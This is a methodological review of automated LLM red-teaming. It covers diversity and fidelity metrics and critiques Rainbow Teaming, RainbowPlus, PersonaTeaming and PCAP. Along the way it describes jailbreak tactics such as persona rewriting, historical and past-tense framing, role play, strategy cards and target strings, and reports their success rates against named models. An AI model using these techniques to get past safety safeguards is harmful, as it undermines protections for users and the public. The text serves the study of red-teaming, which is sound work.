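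Tava's experiment gives stronger evidence that two sets of attacks can be equally varied in meaning but not in strategy. In three training runs, a Qwen2.5-14B attacker model learned to beat Phi-4-mini, another small open model. At the end of both the first and third runs, the mean cosine distance between attacks with the same goal was 0.143, so the two attackers were equally varied on this measure. Yet hypothetical framing made up 79% of successful attacks in the first run and only 32% in the third, where contextual manipulation (an innocent-looking backstory) made up 30% and two other families made up 19% and 17%. The distances don't reveal this large difference in strategy, although the comparison is imperfect because they cover all valid attacks on a small test set, while the family shares cover successful attacks from training.

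Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, found a similar split between goals and tactics. Their system picks a harmful request and a tactic from the WildTeaming collection, tells an attacker model to combine them, and learns from the judge which combinations work. One version strongly favours whatever has worked before. Against Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, the average similarity between this version's successful requests was 0.24, compared with 0.17 when the system combined requests and tactics at random. Its goals were therefore less varied, but it still used about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes, almost as many as random choice did.

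Zymet and colleagues suggest that their targets defend against certain kinds of request but not against certain kinds of tactic. They may be right, but the tactics come from a list of 13,311 short descriptions, and many of these could describe similar strategies. They grouped the successful tactics that a more cautious version used against Llama-3-70B and found nine families. Since 480 different descriptions could easily come from two or three of those families, the count reflects differences in wording more than differences in strategy.

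### Which attacks go into the score

Most of these measures change with sample size, so two studies can use the same formula and still get scores that aren't comparable. In a larger set, each text has more others to overlap with, so Self-BLEU goes up even if the attacker hasn't changed. The common remedy is to draw subsets of equal size from each collection and compare their Self-BLEU scores, as *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes and Perez and colleagues had done the year before.

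The Vendi score has the opposite bias. If an attacker's messages all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, 100 of them give a score of about 19 and 1,000 give the 63 mentioned earlier. Coverage never falls as attacks are added. A small sample also makes a mix of strategies look less even than it is. An attacker that picks among eight families with equal probability has a true chi-square distance of 0, but samples of 20 attacks give 0.35 on average. Mean pairwise distance has no such bias, but it is noisier in small samples.

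The length of the texts also affects measures of variety. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared whole news articles with their own first three sentences, measuring repetition by how much a compression program could shrink each collection. The full articles shrank by a factor of 2.6 and the openings by 2.4, so the same journalists looked more repetitive simply because there was more of their writing. Self-BLEU was only weakly related to length in that comparison. Length can also affect embedding distances, and Tava had to check whether longer attacks explained part of the decline in its Attack Diversity Retention score. Posted jailbreaks tend to be long, so when they are compared with one-line machine attacks, a difference in length can be mistaken for a difference in variety.

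Researchers must also decide whether to count failed attacks. *DiveR-CT* (2024), a method for training varied attackers, computes Self-BLEU, cosine distance and the Vendi score on successful attacks only, and Zymet and colleagues do likewise. Otherwise, an attacker could score as diverse by producing nonsense, which is easy to do. But the score then depends partly on the target's defences. Suppose an attacker spreads its attempts equally over four families, and they succeed 40%, 4%, 4% and 2% of the time. Its normalized entropy is 1.00 over all attempts but 0.51 over successes, because the target blocks three of the families much more often than the first.

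Counting successes can also make a narrow attacker look broad. Zymet and colleagues' aggressive version used 2,613 different requests in its successful attacks on Mistral-7B, slightly more than the 2,408 for random combination. But it succeeded 5,673 times, compared with 2,521 for random combination, so it used fewer than half as many different requests per success.

A measure of variety can be too fine to show whether attacks share a common plan. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had language models repeatedly try to break into the same vulnerable computer system, and divided the number of different sequences of attack phases by the number of runs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.98 over 100 runs and 1.00 over the 56 that succeeded, so nearly every run counted as unique.

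### From diversity to fidelity

None of the formulas so far uses human attacks, so a good diversity score does not show that simulated attacks are realistic. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) checks that its attack scenarios have a mean similarity below 0.7 and that each type of attack makes up 15% to 25% of each domain, then concludes that they represent "diverse, realistic attack patterns". These checks support "diverse" but not "realistic", which would require evidence that real attackers divide their efforts about equally between the types. The collections of human attacks suggest that real attackers rarely do.

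Comparing two mixes of strategies is straightforward. If *q*ᵢ is the share of family *i* among human attacks, then:

total variation distance = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

This is the share of simulated attacks that would have to move to another family for the mixes to match. It runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no family in common. Jensen-Shannon distance is an alternative that uses entropy. Let *m* be the average of the two mixes and *H* the entropy of a mix, this time with logarithms to base 2:

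Jensen-Shannon distance = √( *H*(*m*) − ½*H*(*p*) − ½*H*(*q*) )

It also runs from 0 to 1, but it gives more weight to differences in rare families. A drop in a family's share from 5% to 1% changes the measure more than a drop from 50% to 46%, while total variation treats the two drops alike.

An attacker can score higher than another on diversity but lower on fidelity, as an invented example shows. Suppose human attackers use four attack families in the proportions 50, 30, 15 and 5%. Attacker X uses each family 25% of the time, attacker Y uses them at 48, 32, 14 and 6%, and attacker Z reverses the human proportions, at 5, 15, 30 and 50%.

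| | Mix of families (%) | Normalized entropy | Chi-square distance from uniform | Total variation from humans | Jensen-Shannon distance from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50, 30, 15, 5 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker X | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Attacker Y | 48, 32, 14, 6 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attacker Z | 5, 15, 30, 50 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

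X has the best possible diversity scores, but it is ten times as far from the humans as Y is. Ranking the attackers by entropy alone would put X first. Choosing the attacker whose entropy matches the human value would also fail, because entropy doesn't depend on which family has which share. Z matches the human value exactly and is the least faithful of the three.

A matching mix isn't enough either, since Y could use the right families in polished prose that no human attacker would bother to write. One way to compare whole messages is to train a classifier to tell human attacks from simulated ones, then test it on equal numbers of new examples. If the two kinds are indistinguishable, no classifier can do better than 50% on average. The best possible accuracy is ½(1 + total variation), where total variation is now measured between the human and simulated distributions of whatever input the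 classifier is given. Given only the family labels, it could reach 65% against X and 51.5% against Y. With the full text, it could do much better against both.

A classifier may rely on trivial differences. If people make typing errors and the attacker model doesn't, accuracy could approach 100% even though the strategies are identical. Low accuracy isn't conclusive either, because the classifier may be weak. It helps to match the two sets of attacks by goal and length first, and then to check which features the classifier used.

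Precision and recall measure two ways a simulation can go wrong. Precision is the share of simulated attacks that resemble some human attack, and recall is the share of human attacks that resemble some simulated one. To calculate precision, a researcher embeds both sets and counts a simulated attack as a match if it is at least as close to a human attack as that human attack's nearest human neighbours are. Recall is calculated the same way with the two sets swapped. If a few of a shop's customers had tried the copy editor's story, a model that sent only that story would have high precision and very low recall. A model that tried everything, including the sonnet and the question in Latin, might have high recall and low precision. Neither measure depends much on how often each kind of attack occurs. At the level of families, X, Y and Z would all score 100% on both, so researchers also need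 to compare frequencies.

*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes a related test called reverse perplexity. The researcher trains a small language model on only the generated texts and measures how well it predicts human-written ones. If the generated texts lack a style or topic found in the human texts, the small model will predict that material poorly, which worsens the score.

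Research on image generators has used reference-based measures for years, but several of the red-teaming studies most concerned with diversity don't use them. Deng, Wang, Zymet and their colleagues score their attacks without a human reference set. So does Tava, who compares attacks against the attacker model before training and acknowledges that human strategy coverage remains unmeasured. Perez and colleagues did have human attacks, and they searched the human messages for their machine-written phrases, which amounts to a rough check of precision. To compare variety, however, they only compared two diversity scores, a test that attacker Z would have passed.

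A fidelity score also needs a baseline, because two samples of people don't match perfectly. Two groups of 100 attacks drawn from the invented human population would have a total variation of about 0.09 on average, by chance alone. With 1,000 attacks in each group, it would still be about 0.03, as much as the true difference between the invented humans and Y. Real groups of people differ by far more than chance. The topic shares from Weidinger and colleagues' comparison put the total variation between the DEF CON participants and Anthropic's crowdworkers at 0.25 or more. These two red teams are nearly as far apart in topic as X is from the invented humans in strategy, so an attacker model that imitated one team perfectly would look like a poor simulation of the other.

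## PersonaTeaming: rewriting attack prompts through a persona

Researchers can use a grid of harms and attack styles to generate attacks as well as to score a set of them for variety. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) had an attacker model fill such a grid cell by cell. In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) changed the search to keep far more of the attacks it found. PersonaTeaming adds a persona to every rewrite in RainbowPlus. This makes it a convenient test of personas, because the same search without them serves as the control.

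### Filling the grid

The grid in Rainbow Teaming has ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, including slang, role play, authority claims and historical scenarios. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats four steps:

1. A program draws a prompt from the grid and picks a different cell to aim for, preferring cells whose prompts are still weak.
2. The attacker model rewrites the prompt for the new risk category, then rewrites it again for the new attack style.
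3. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the original prompt.
4. The target model answers. The judge model compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt drew, and the prompt behind the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the success rates count only the prompt kept in each cell, leaving out the many that were rejected.

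The grid makes the attacker model try styles it might otherwise not use. But each prompt is labeled with the cell it was generated for, and no classifier checks whether it fits. The categories also overlap, so one prompt can fit many cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed step 3, the search reused its best prompts across the grid. The ASR rose from 92% to 99%, while Self-BLEU, which measures repeated wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search also can't add new styles, because people choose the ten styles in advance.

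RainbowPlus lets a cell hold any number of prompts. The judge scores each answer separately, and the method keeps every prompt whose score is above a threshold. Against Ministral-8B, a small 2024 model, Dang and colleagues collected about 10,400 prompts, compared with Rainbow Teaming's 100, and the best prompts from each cell were as varied in wording as Rainbow Teaming's. On HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful requests, RainbowPlus succeeded on 29% of requests against GPT-4o mini but only 6% against GPT-4.1 nano, where a rival method, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 20.5%. RainbowPlus is therefore a respectable baseline for PersonaTeaming, though not the strongest one for every target.

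### Adding a person

Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) objected in *Persona Teaming* that these grids specify what an attacker wants and how the attacker asks, but not who the attacker is. In May 2026, Deng and colleagues followed up with a longer paper that adds five target models and a user study.

They wrote four personas by hand. Two are "red-teaming experts": a political strategist in Washington who excels at psychological manipulation, and a historian in Moscow, the "historical revisionist", who uses historical context to justify controversial views. The other two are ordinary AI users. One is a stay-at-home mother in Austin who plans meals with AI and sometimes feels isolated late at night, and the other is a yoga instructor in Pittsburgh who likes natural remedies. The ordinary users have fuller demographic profiles, down to religion, party and wealth. (The strategist is 35 and has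 more than two decades of experience, so he must have started by the age of fifteen.)

The mother's profile gives her no reason to attack a chatbot, so the hostility has to come from the attacker model's instruction to write a new harmful prompt that fits how the person would think and communicate.

To avoid writing every persona by hand, Deng and colleagues also built a generator:

1. GPT-4o reads the seed prompt and invents a persona to suit it, with the handwritten ones as examples.
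2. GPT-4o then scores the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 on how well each would produce harmful variations of that prompt. It considers their background, their behaviour, the match between their skills and the topic, and whether they offer an unusual angle.
3. The persona with the higher score does the rewriting. Ties go to the newcomer, which, according to Deng and colleagues, keeps the search from settling on a single persona.

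None of the criteria covers whether such a person exists or would ever attack a chatbot. The scoring favours useful attackers, so there is no reason to expect the personas it selects to resemble the public. It may also filter out few personas. In the 2025 experiment the generator produced 200 different expert personas in 200 rounds, and if that figure counts the personas that did the rewriting, the new persona was chosen every time. GPT-4o also tended to invent experts when the instruction called for ordinary people, so Deng and colleagues had to repeat the point in capital letters.

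### What the personas changed

The 2026 experiment has nine conditions. One is plain RainbowPlus, four add a handwritten persona to it, two add generated experts or generated ordinary users, and two use the generators without the grid. Deng and colleagues ran all nine against GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), and Gemini 2.5 (Flash and Pro). These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the strongest models of December 2026. Every condition started from the same selection of up to 150 HarmBench requests, and GPT-4o both wrote the attacks and judged the answers.

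ASR is the share of attacks that succeed. An attack succeeds if the judge labels the answer unsafe, whether or not it fulfills the original request. Diversity is 1 − Self-BLEU, computed on single words. The table gives averages over the six targets.

| Condition | ASR | Rounds with at least one success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone (baseline) | 0.153 | 0.582 | 0.592 |
| + political strategist | 0.210 | 0.677 | 0.553 |
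| + historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.780 | 0.580 |
| + stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.545 | 0.565 |
| + yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.553 | 0.633 |
| + generated experts | 0.223 | 0.622 | 0.632 |
| + generated ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.608 | 0.670 |
| Generated experts, no grid | 0.190 | 0.570 | 0.510 |
| Generated ordinary users, no grid | 0.142 | 0.568 | 0.535 |

The historical revisionist has the highest ASR, 68% above the baseline, and a slightly lower diversity score. Generated experts improve on the baseline on both measures, and Deng and colleagues recommend them as the best compromise. Generated ordinary users have the most varied wording but hardly raise the ASR, and the two handwritten ordinary users fall below the baseline.

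The handwritten experts probably reduce diversity more than these averages suggest. Deng and colleagues also report scores for each target, and the diversity scores average about 0.54 for the revisionist and 0.50 for the strategist, rather than 0.580 and 0.553. The average success rates do match the per-target results, apart from rounding.

The effect of a persona also depends heavily on the target. The revisionist raised the ASR on GPT-4o from 11% to 28%, but by only three percentage points on each Gemini model. Generated experts did no better than the baseline on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the 2025 paper, which targeted only GPT-4o, every persona that Deng and colleagues added to RainbowPlus raised the ASR, including the mother and the yoga instructor (13% each). When they added five more targets, the averages for those two personas fell below the baseline. They give no margins of error for the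 success rates, and gaps of one or two points could easily be chance.

The generated experts look less impressive in the third column of the table. On GPT-4o, where each condition had 200 rounds of ten rewrites, they raised the ASR from 11% to 23%, but the share of rounds with at least one success rose only from 44% to 47%. A successful round therefore contained about five working attacks instead of two or three. The generated experts mostly found more working attacks in rounds that already had one, which helps little in a stress test that needs only one. The revisionist did better by this standard, with at least one success in 78% of rounds.

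Without the grid, both generators' attacks succeeded less often and were much less varied. The worst case was Qwen2.5-72B, where the prompts from generated ordinary users ended up close to the original requests and diversity fell to 0.10. Oddly, 21% of these attacks worked, compared with 10% for the baseline, so barely altered requests seem to have done twice as well as elaborate rewrites. None of the nine conditions used the HarmBench requests unaltered, so we can't tell from this experiment how much any of the rewriting helped.

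### Motives and demographic details

Deng and colleagues suggest that the experts' stated motives and goals raise success, while the demographic and everyday details more prominent in the ordinary users raise variety by supplying new settings and vocabulary. This is plausible, since an attacker model can do more with a grudge or an ambition than with a party affiliation. But there are only four handwritten personas, and the experts differ from the ordinary users in motive, occupation, skills and demographic detail at once.

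The skills are a particular problem because some of them are attack strategies. The strategist's description includes psychological manipulation, and the revisionist's includes using historical context to justify controversial views. Such descriptions give the attacker model advice on how to attack, which could raise the ASR even if the person described had no motive.

The two generators also use different instructions. GPT-4o is told to invent an expert who would be good at "harmful variations" of the prompt, or an ordinary user who would be good at "interesting variations". This difference in wording may explain part of the gap between 0.223 and 0.160.

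The evidence on demographic details is mixed. The mother and the yoga instructor have the same kind of profile, yet the mother's attacks are less diverse than the baseline and the yoga instructor's are more diverse. Changing the persona from round to round seems to matter more, since many different people will use more varied words than one person, whatever their religion or wealth. Generated personas score about 0.07 higher in diversity than handwritten ones, for both experts and ordinary users, while ordinary users score less than 0.04 higher than experts.

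Word overlap is also a weak test of the claim, because a mention of toddlers or yoga mats raises the score as much as a new idea does. Deng and colleagues add a measure that uses embeddings. For each successful attack, they subtract the embedding of the seed prompt, *s*, from the embedding of the attack, *a*, to represent what the rewriting changed. They then average the distance between these changes over all pairs of successful attacks:

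distance between changes *i* and *j* = ‖(*a*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ) − (*a*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ)‖

Generated ordinary users also score highest on this measure, at 1.762 against 1.697 for the baseline. But the measure also rises with the variety of the seed prompts. If every successful attack were the same sentence, *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ would cancel out and leave the distance between two seeds, which is large because the seeds are requests for different things. Attacks that all use a single strategy can therefore still score high.

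A better test would change one attribute at a time, for example by giving the mother a grievance or removing the strategist's ambitions, and keep the rest of the description the same. It would also need many more than four personas, so that one persona's fondness for history couldn't determine the result.

### Historical framing under the personas

The revisionist's success may have little to do with motive. Historical scenarios are already one of the ten attack styles in the Rainbow Teaming grid, and a persona who loves history probably applies that style to requests that would otherwise have used a different one. Deng and colleagues proposed in 2025 that setting requests in earlier eras might explain the result. *PAST2HARM* (2026) argues that putting a request in the past tense can weaken a model's refusals even without a persona. A condition that set every request in the past without the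 persona would show how much the persona adds.

Deng and colleagues' analysis of distinctive words supports the same conclusion. They used TF-IDF, a standard method for finding terms that are common in one set of texts and rare in another, to compare successful and unsuccessful attacks in four conditions. The same lists appear in both papers, so the results come from GPT-4o alone. The table below sorts the top ten terms in each condition by whether they refer to the past.

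| Condition | Terms that point to the past | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8, including "historical figures", "prohibition" and "era" | "acts", "distribute" |
| Stay-at-home mother | 6, including "1920s", "prohibition era" and "great depression" | "homemade", "strategies", "secretly", "mom discreetly" |
| Generated ordinary users | 3 ("historical", "early", "roaring") | 7, including "story", "convince" and "compelling narrative" |
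| Generated experts | 1 ("did") | 9, including "narrative", "charismatic" and "spin" |

Deng and colleagues cite "homemade" and "mom discreetly" as signs that a single persona can bring in a distinctive perspective. Those terms do fit the persona, a 34-year-old mother with an Instagram account, but most of the terms on her list don't. Her successful attacks stand out for their references to Prohibition and the Great Depression, probably because the grid repeatedly calls for historical scenarios whichever persona is in use, and GPT-4o was weak against them. If so, the persona changed who was asking but not the attack strategy.

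The generated personas seem to have moved away from history and towards storytelling and persuasion. Deng and colleagues suggest that the terms for ordinary users may reflect how everyday people talk to chatbots. But the experiment included no everyday people for comparison, and "compelling narrative" sounds at least as much like GPT-4o's writing as like everyday speech.

Ten terms per condition can't settle the matter. "Historical", "historical figure" and "historical figures" take up three places on one list, and TF-IDF shows which terms distinguish successes from failures, not how common each strategy is. A count of successes by attack style would be much more informative and should be easy to produce, because every prompt in the grid is labeled with the style the program requested.

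### Practitioners who wrote their own personas

The 2026 paper also describes PersonaTeaming Playground, an interface in which people write a persona, receive attacks based on it, and edit the persona or the attacks. Deng and colleagues tested it with 11 practitioners who evaluate or red-team generative AI at work. Participants first rewrote three seed prompts by hand for about ten minutes, then spent another ten minutes using the Rainbow Teaming categories and about thirty using the Playground.

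Ten of the 11 participants wrote a persona about themselves, usually with hobbies such as cooking or hiking. When they wrote about someone else in the third person, they tended to invent a skilled outsider, such as a spy who posed as an English teacher in Moscow. They were also more reluctant to escalate towards harmful content in the first person. One participant said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back", and that the third person felt more like an experiment. The participant who never wrote a first-person persona preferred fictional characters.

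This matters for anyone who collects personas from real people, because the most authentic descriptions may involve the most self-censorship. Deng and colleagues suggest that fictional characters might protect testers from distress, but acknowledge that the results may then be less realistic. The third-person characters also often had expertise in deception, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pronoun.

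Participants who edited the generated attacks more often had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One person wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times. The person who wrote the most personas made three edits and never succeeded. Deng and colleagues conclude that refining attacks is more productive than adding personas. That may be right, but each edit is also another chance to succeed, and writing personas leaves less time for editing. The study had 11 participants, all from the researchers' own network, and because the sessions ran in a fixed order, it can't separate the benefit of the tool from the effect of practice.

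The study also comes closest of anything in either paper to checking fidelity, since participants could read attacks that GPT-4o had written in their name. All of them were surprised, and said they would never have thought of taking the prompts in those directions. One participant had written as a product designer and got back an attack by a designer who resented accessibility work and wanted help arguing against it. Another called some of the attacks plausible and useful but "not necessarily things I would do or say". A third thought most of them sounded like an outsider describing a group, not like a member of it. Participants valued the surprise, which is an advantage for brainstorming, but the attacks seem to have simulated these 11 people poorly.

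Neither paper compares the attacks with ones written by real strategists, historians, mothers or yoga instructors. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had not designed the method to realistically emulate what people with these backgrounds would do. They also described the personas as "fairly stereotypical" at times. In 2026, they recommended that people with relevant experience review or help write personas for high-stakes uses.

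The 2026 paper also proposes using the personas to check whether a model's safeguards hold equally well for all its users. Deng and colleagues therefore want testers to report the personas that fail as well as those that succeed. That is sensible, but the check would have to keep the request the same and change only the person. PersonaTeaming changes both, so when the strategist succeeds and the mother doesn't, it may be because they asked for different things.

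## Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting: a separate search for each persona

PersonaTeaming runs a single search, even when the persona changes from round to round. Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP), a method from IBM Research and Trinity College Dublin, runs a separate search for each persona. Two papers from 2026 describe it. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)*, by Morasso, Halimi and colleagues, concentrates on the attacks, while the other paper, by Morasso and colleagues, also uses them to train defences. Both papers test the personas and the attack strategies separately, which Deng and colleagues didn't do.

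### From one search to six

PCAP extends Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which grew out of PAIR, a simpler form of the automated loop. TAP writes several drafts at once, filters out those that stray from the goal and builds on the best. It is a beam search, so it follows many lines of attack but keeps only a fixed number after each round. In Morasso and colleagues' setup, the attacker model writes three new versions of every message it has kept, and the program carries the ten highest-scoring messages into the next round.

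The search ends when an answer scores 10, or after ten rounds. It begins with one message, so the first three rounds produce up to 3, 9 and 27 candidates, and each later round up to 30. A search that never succeeds therefore sends at most 249 messages. The target receives each message without the earlier ones, so these are single-turn attacks.

Keeping only the best ten saves effort, but it can narrow the search. In the bookshop example, if the copy-editor story keeps scoring 6 while the request for a sonnet scores 2, ten versions of the copy-editor story will soon fill the beam.

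PCAP's first change is to generate personas. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, invents them from random demographic details. The model is prompted to write two characters at a time, one of them morally questionable, and the program keeps only that one. Morasso and colleagues mention doctors and curious students as possible personas, but their one full example is a 60-year-old transport manager from Peru who has smuggled antiquities, secretly funds rebel groups and keeps a parrot that mimics diplomatic speeches. The attackers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed were varied, but not in the way this persona suggests.

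Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then rewords the goal to fit the persona's circumstances. (GPT-OSS 120B refused to reword harmful goals.) According to the shorter paper's pseudocode, TAP's filter compares each message with the reworded goal instead of the original. If the rewording makes the goal milder, the filter will let milder messages through.

Each persona also receives two strategy cards, chosen at random from a set of twelve. Each card briefly describes one strategy, such as role play, historical context or deliberate misspelling, and gives two examples with an explanation of why they work. The attacker is told to use only those two strategies. Under TAP, every search gets the same two examples.

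Finally, the method runs a separate beam search for each persona in parallel until one search succeeds, so one persona's best idea can't displace another's. The attacker model has to write in the persona's voice and draw on its job, expertise and hobbies. For example, a persona who plays chess might open by mentioning chess.

### More successes, and more queries

The experiment used 50 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. GPT-OSS 120B, which is well behind the strongest models of December 2026, was both the target and the judge. Five attacker models each ran TAP and PCAP three times, with six personas in PCAP. ASR here is the share of requests for which at least one message scored 10.

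The table gives TAP's result first and PCAP's second. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Attacker model | ASR (%) | Successful messages per goal | Queries per goal | Successful messages per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7 → 97.3 | 0.72 → 2.98 | 56 → 90 | 1.28 → 3.30 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7 → 98.7 | 1.05 → 1.98 | 37 → 169 | 2.83 → 1.17 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0 → 98.0 | 0.43 → 2.41 | 69 → 136 | 0.62 → 1.78 |
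| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0 → 100.0 | 1.24 → 4.18 | 30 → 88 | 4.16 → 4.75 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3 → 99.3 | 0.79 → 2.49 | 53 → 99 | 1.49 → 2.51 |

PCAP raised the ASR of every attacker, most of all for those that did badly under TAP. Llama refused to work on one of the 50 goals, which accounts for most of its remaining shortfall. PCAP also sent more messages with every attacker, but four of the five still found more successful messages per query. The exception, Granite 3.3 8B, needed more than four times as many queries to find less than twice as many successful messages.

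The two methods also differ in a second way, unrelated to personas. TAP's instructions give the attacker model a "target string", an agreeable sentence that the target model's answer should start with. Morasso and colleagues noticed that some attackers, including Kimi K2.5, were building their messages around this sentence. They removed it from PCAP and reran it, and the table shows the results of those runs. They report no runs of TAP without the target string.

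Fortunately, they do report PCAP's results with the sentence still in place, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Attacker model | ASR, TAP (%) | ASR, PCAP with target string (%) | Successes per 100 queries, TAP | Successes per 100 queries, PCAP with target string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7 | 96.6 | 1.28 | 1.85 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7 | 81.2 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0 | 89.2 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
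| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 4.16 | 1.96 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3 | 95.2 | 1.49 | 1.34 |

Llama, Mixtral and the smaller Granite model still show large gains in ASR. But Granite 3.3 8B now does worse with personas and cards than without them, and only two of the five attackers are more efficient than under TAP. Much of PCAP's apparent efficiency therefore comes from deleting one sentence, and deleting it might have helped TAP as well.

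### What TAP could do with the same budget

A fair baseline would also allow TAP as many queries as PCAP, for example by restarting it on the goals it had failed. If a restart succeeded as often as a first attempt, one restart would raise TAP's success rate on Granite 3.3 8B to 98.7%, the same as PCAP's, with about 41 queries per goal instead of 169. On Llama, up to two restarts would reach 92% with about 90 queries per goal, the same number as PCAP. On Granite 4.0 H Tiny, two restarts would also use about as many queries as PCAP but reach only 79%.

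These estimates are optimistic, because the goals that remain after a failed search are probably harder. Morasso and colleagues ran TAP three times on the same 50 goals, so they could get real figures without sending another query by counting the goals that at least one run solved. Instead, they extrapolate their equal-budget reference from TAP's run with Granite 3.3 8B, assuming that TAP would stay as efficient over several searches.

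One variant of PCAP filters out similar candidates before querying the target, which brings its query count close to TAP's for two attackers. It discards any candidate whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.75 to another candidate's. With this filter, Granite 4.0 H Tiny succeeded on 96.1% of goals using 70 queries per goal, while TAP reached 41.0% with almost exactly as many. Llama reached 94.6% with 62 queries, against TAP's 57.7% with 56. The difference in query count can't explain gains this large. However, Granite 3.3 8B fell to 87.3%, slightly below TAP, and still used more than twice as many queries. PCAP therefore seems to improve on TAP only for some attackers, and to waste queries for others.

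That still leaves open whether the personas are responsible. Neither paper includes the most informative baseline, which would run six parallel searches with two random cards each and no personas. The separate beams, the strategies and the number of chances would be the same, so any remaining difference would come from the personas and their reworded goals.

### Cards against personas

The papers include an ablation, an experiment that adds the parts of a method separately. With Llama as the attacker, the cards alone raised TAP's ASR by 34.7 points, to about 92%. The full method's gain is 39.6 points in the longer paper's main text and 37.0 in its appendix. Personas and reworded goals therefore added only 2 to 5 points to the gain from the cards, or one to three of the 50 goals. With Granite 3.3 8B, the cards added 7.3 points and the full method about 10.

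Personas without cards mainly increased the number of successful messages per goal, by 1.42 with Llama and 0.42 with Granite. The cards hardly changed this number. Morasso and colleagues conclude that strategies improve "tactical precision" while personas broaden coverage.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for Llama. It's also expected, because the cards are a short manual on attacking a language model. The second half is weaker, because using six personas also meant running six searches. In the opening round, TAP sends the target up to three messages, while six parallel searches send up to 18. All the searches stop once one succeeds, but several can succeed in the same round. The number of successful messages would therefore probably rise even if all six personas were identical.

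Adding personas also made little difference to ASR beyond a certain point. With two cards per persona, ASR for Llama was 94.7% with three personas and 98.0% with fifteen. For Granite 3.3 8B it rose from 87.3% to 100%, but with three personas it was no better than TAP's. Changing the number of cards per persona from two to four had even less effect, which the shorter paper cites as evidence that personas matter more than strategies. But most of these runs had almost no room to improve, and all of them used cards. They therefore can't show the effect of removing the cards, which the ablation suggests would greatly reduce ASR for Llama.

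### How varied the attacks are

Morasso and colleagues had GPT-OSS 120B label the strategies in the successful messages. TAP's successes relied heavily on role play, while PCAP's included more imaginary scenarios, historical settings and persuasion. Averaged over the attackers, the chi-square distance from an even mix of strategies was 6.38 for TAP and 1.87 for PCAP. With twelve strategies, this is roughly equivalent to TAP using one or two strategies equally often and PCAP using about four.

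This is a large change, but the method produces some of it. The program deals the cards at random and the attacker isn't allowed to use any others, so the attempts should be fairly even. The successes are less even than expected. Each card goes to one persona in six on average, yet role play typically appears in 30 to 50% of PCAP's successes. Perhaps role play worked better than the other strategies. The attacker's general instructions also recommend role-playing scenarios, whatever cards the persona holds, so some attackers may have used role play without the card.

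TAP's score is also flawed. Morasso and colleagues write that the target string can distort the mix of strategies, and they cite TAP's mix as an example. The comparison is therefore between an attacker with a known distortion and one without it.

A more even mix of strategies does not by itself make the attacks more like people's, since human attackers favour some strategies over others. PCAP may have moved closer to the human mix or past it. To find out, someone would have to label a reference set of human attacks with the same twelve cards and measure how far PCAP's mix is from the human one.

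Successful PCAP messages for the same goal had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 to 0.67, below the 0.75 threshold under which Morasso and colleagues count two messages as different in meaning. They give no such figure for TAP, so there is no baseline for comparison. Comparing successes would be difficult anyway, because TAP usually finds only about one per goal and measuring similarity takes at least two.

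The same problem may affect the Self-BLEU scores of 0.02 to 0.08, which Morasso and colleagues cite as evidence of varied wording. Those scores are oddly low for a measure of single-word overlap. If goals with only one success count as having no overlap, they would pull the average down.

Even with different personas and cards, over a third of the candidate messages were near-duplicates by the researchers' own standard. Their similarity filter removed 35% of Llama's candidates in each round and more than 40% of those from the two Granite models.

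### Whether the successes are real

All of these results depend on GPT-OSS 120B's verdicts on its own answers. Morasso and colleagues checked some of these verdicts against one human annotator and found a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.65, which they call strong. This is higher than the 0.49 between Ganguli and colleagues' attackers and reviewers, but the model could still have misjudged a good number of answers. A second annotator would have shown how much people agree with each other.

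Mistakes by the judge matter more for PCAP than for TAP because PCAP sends more messages. Suppose the judge wrongly gave a 10 to one harmless answer in 200. A search that sent 37 messages would have a 17% chance of at least one false success, and one that sent 169 would have a 57% chance. The attacker model also revises its messages to raise the score, so its later messages may be more likely to draw harmless answers that this judge mistakes for harmful ones.

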